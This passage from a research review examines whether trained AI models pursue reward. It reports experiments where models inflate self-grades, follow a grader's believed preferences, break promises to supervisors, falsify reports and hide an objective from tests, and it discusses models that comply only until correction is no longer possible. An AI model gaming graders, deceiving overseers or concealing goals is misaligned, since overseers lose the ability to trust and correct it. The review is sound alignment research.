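When the Llama model graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Linking the grade to reward therefore added about 0.37, and the models were overconfident even without that link. Inflation was much lower, about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer.

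These models learned to raise their scores, but they may not have been pursuing reward. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, which makes high grades more likely whenever high grades bring reward, even in a network with no concept of reward. Mistral inflated its grades but still did the task, reaching an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic. Africa and Ting warn that removing the link between grades and reward may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades, since they might do so to influence decisions about their deployment.

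Counts of tampering can easily mislead, as Metoyer's agents show. In the first task, all 80 agents that could reset their internal needs did so more than five times per episode, so the study labelled them repeat tamperers. But an agent choosing actions at random would reset them about 91 times in a full-length episode. When the needs grew slowly, the agents used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance.

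The agents also earned little reward, with an average total of about 0.7 on layouts where a good solution was worth at least 1.462. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door, whereas a system that planned for reward would have finished the task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test would have the grader and the developers want different things, so that the model has to choose between them. Stating the conflict in a prompt doesn't work well, because capable models recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues report one transcript in which a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice.

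The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. In one set, for example, the automated grader prefers one harmless coding style and the users prefer another. A second set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.

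The conflict in each set is essential. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that the users shared it, and follow it to please them. Let R₁ be the rate at which a copy uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it and the users don't, and R₂ the rate when it believes the opposite. The measure is

logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)).

A positive value means the model's behaviour follows the grader more than the users. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party a model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

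They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly, whichever party the researchers set against it. The models' behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents generally.

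Another test concerned honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

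The difference on the logit scale is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

These results are hard to explain by habit alone. Both copies of the late version had the same history of reinforcement, apart from the documents, but behaved very differently because they had different beliefs about the grader. This counts against the general claim that trained systems won't aim at what is rewarded. It does not contradict Turner's 2025 note, since language models can think about graders before reinforcement learning begins.

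Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

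The evidence about training over time comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. For instance, both sets made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because so many documents discussed honesty. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, and do not claim that it governs everything the model does.

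### Grader awareness, and its possible motives

Findings from other laboratories suggest that o3 is not unusual. Højmark and colleagues summarise several findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. This contradicts Turner's expectation that a network would have little use for such a representation.

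OpenAI now tracks "verbalized metagaming", which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. The card also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, participants asked whether safety training removes the drive towards reward or only hides it. One answered that the drive was "definitely not completely undone", but that the biggest question was still how much of it had only been hidden.

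Researchers can also train a model to have such a goal on purpose. Anthropic trained a Llama language model to exploit the biases of reward models, and confirmed by testing it in situations outside its training data that it had adopted the objective of getting high scores from reward models. The model hid this objective from automated tests. This shows that a network can have such a goal, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

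Even a model that consistently follows its grader may not value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, where approval is the final goal, from instrumental reward-seeking, where the model wants approval to protect something else, such as its current objective. Their measure can't distinguish the two, because a model that cared only about reward and a model that feared modification could both break the promise in 87% of trials under one belief and in 9% under the other.

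The distinction matters because the two motives lead to different failures. A terminal reward-seeker has the motive Cohen describes and would take control of its reward if it could. An instrumental one resembles the agent in *Corrigibility* that behaves as intended only until nobody can correct it. It has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect it. A commenter on the evidence from OpenAI's models noted that honesty tests would normally help separate the two motives. But in almost any situation, the model in question reasoned at length about what the test was really for, and its answers could be interpreted in nearly any way.

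### The same gap for a utility function

Everitt and Hutter's 2021 paper covers only the objective that designers use in training. Its diagrams show what an agent would have an incentive to do if it pursued that objective, not whether a trained system does pursue it. This limits the proposed remedy as well as the original worry, because if training with reward does not make reward the system's goal, training with a utility function does not make that function its goal either.

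In an example that Højmark and colleagues cite, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been during training. If the designer replaced the reward with a utility function that counts the coins collected, the function would return the same numbers on every training level. REINFORCE uses only these numbers, so it would make the same updates and produce the same network, which would still run to the right. The same is true of any two objectives that agree on every episode the agent experiences.

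The designer has more control if the program evaluates the utility function each time it acts. Everitt and Hutter's planner does this, so the function directly determines its choice. But practical systems rely on trained networks to propose actions or estimate their value, and those networks may have learned something other than the function. Modification-Considering Value Learning screens experiences with an explicit reward model, but a trained network still chooses the actions.

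A language model trained with reinforcement learning usually has no separate planner that uses a utility function. Its developers can choose what to reinforce, but they don't write its goal. If they replaced a test-based grader with a program that predicted each answer's outcome and scored it with a fixed utility function, that program would be another grader. A model that had learned to satisfy graders could then aim for high scores from the program, and would produce good outcomes only where the program predicted them correctly. To find out whether a model was pursuing the score or the real outcome, researchers would again have to make it believe that the two favoured different answers.
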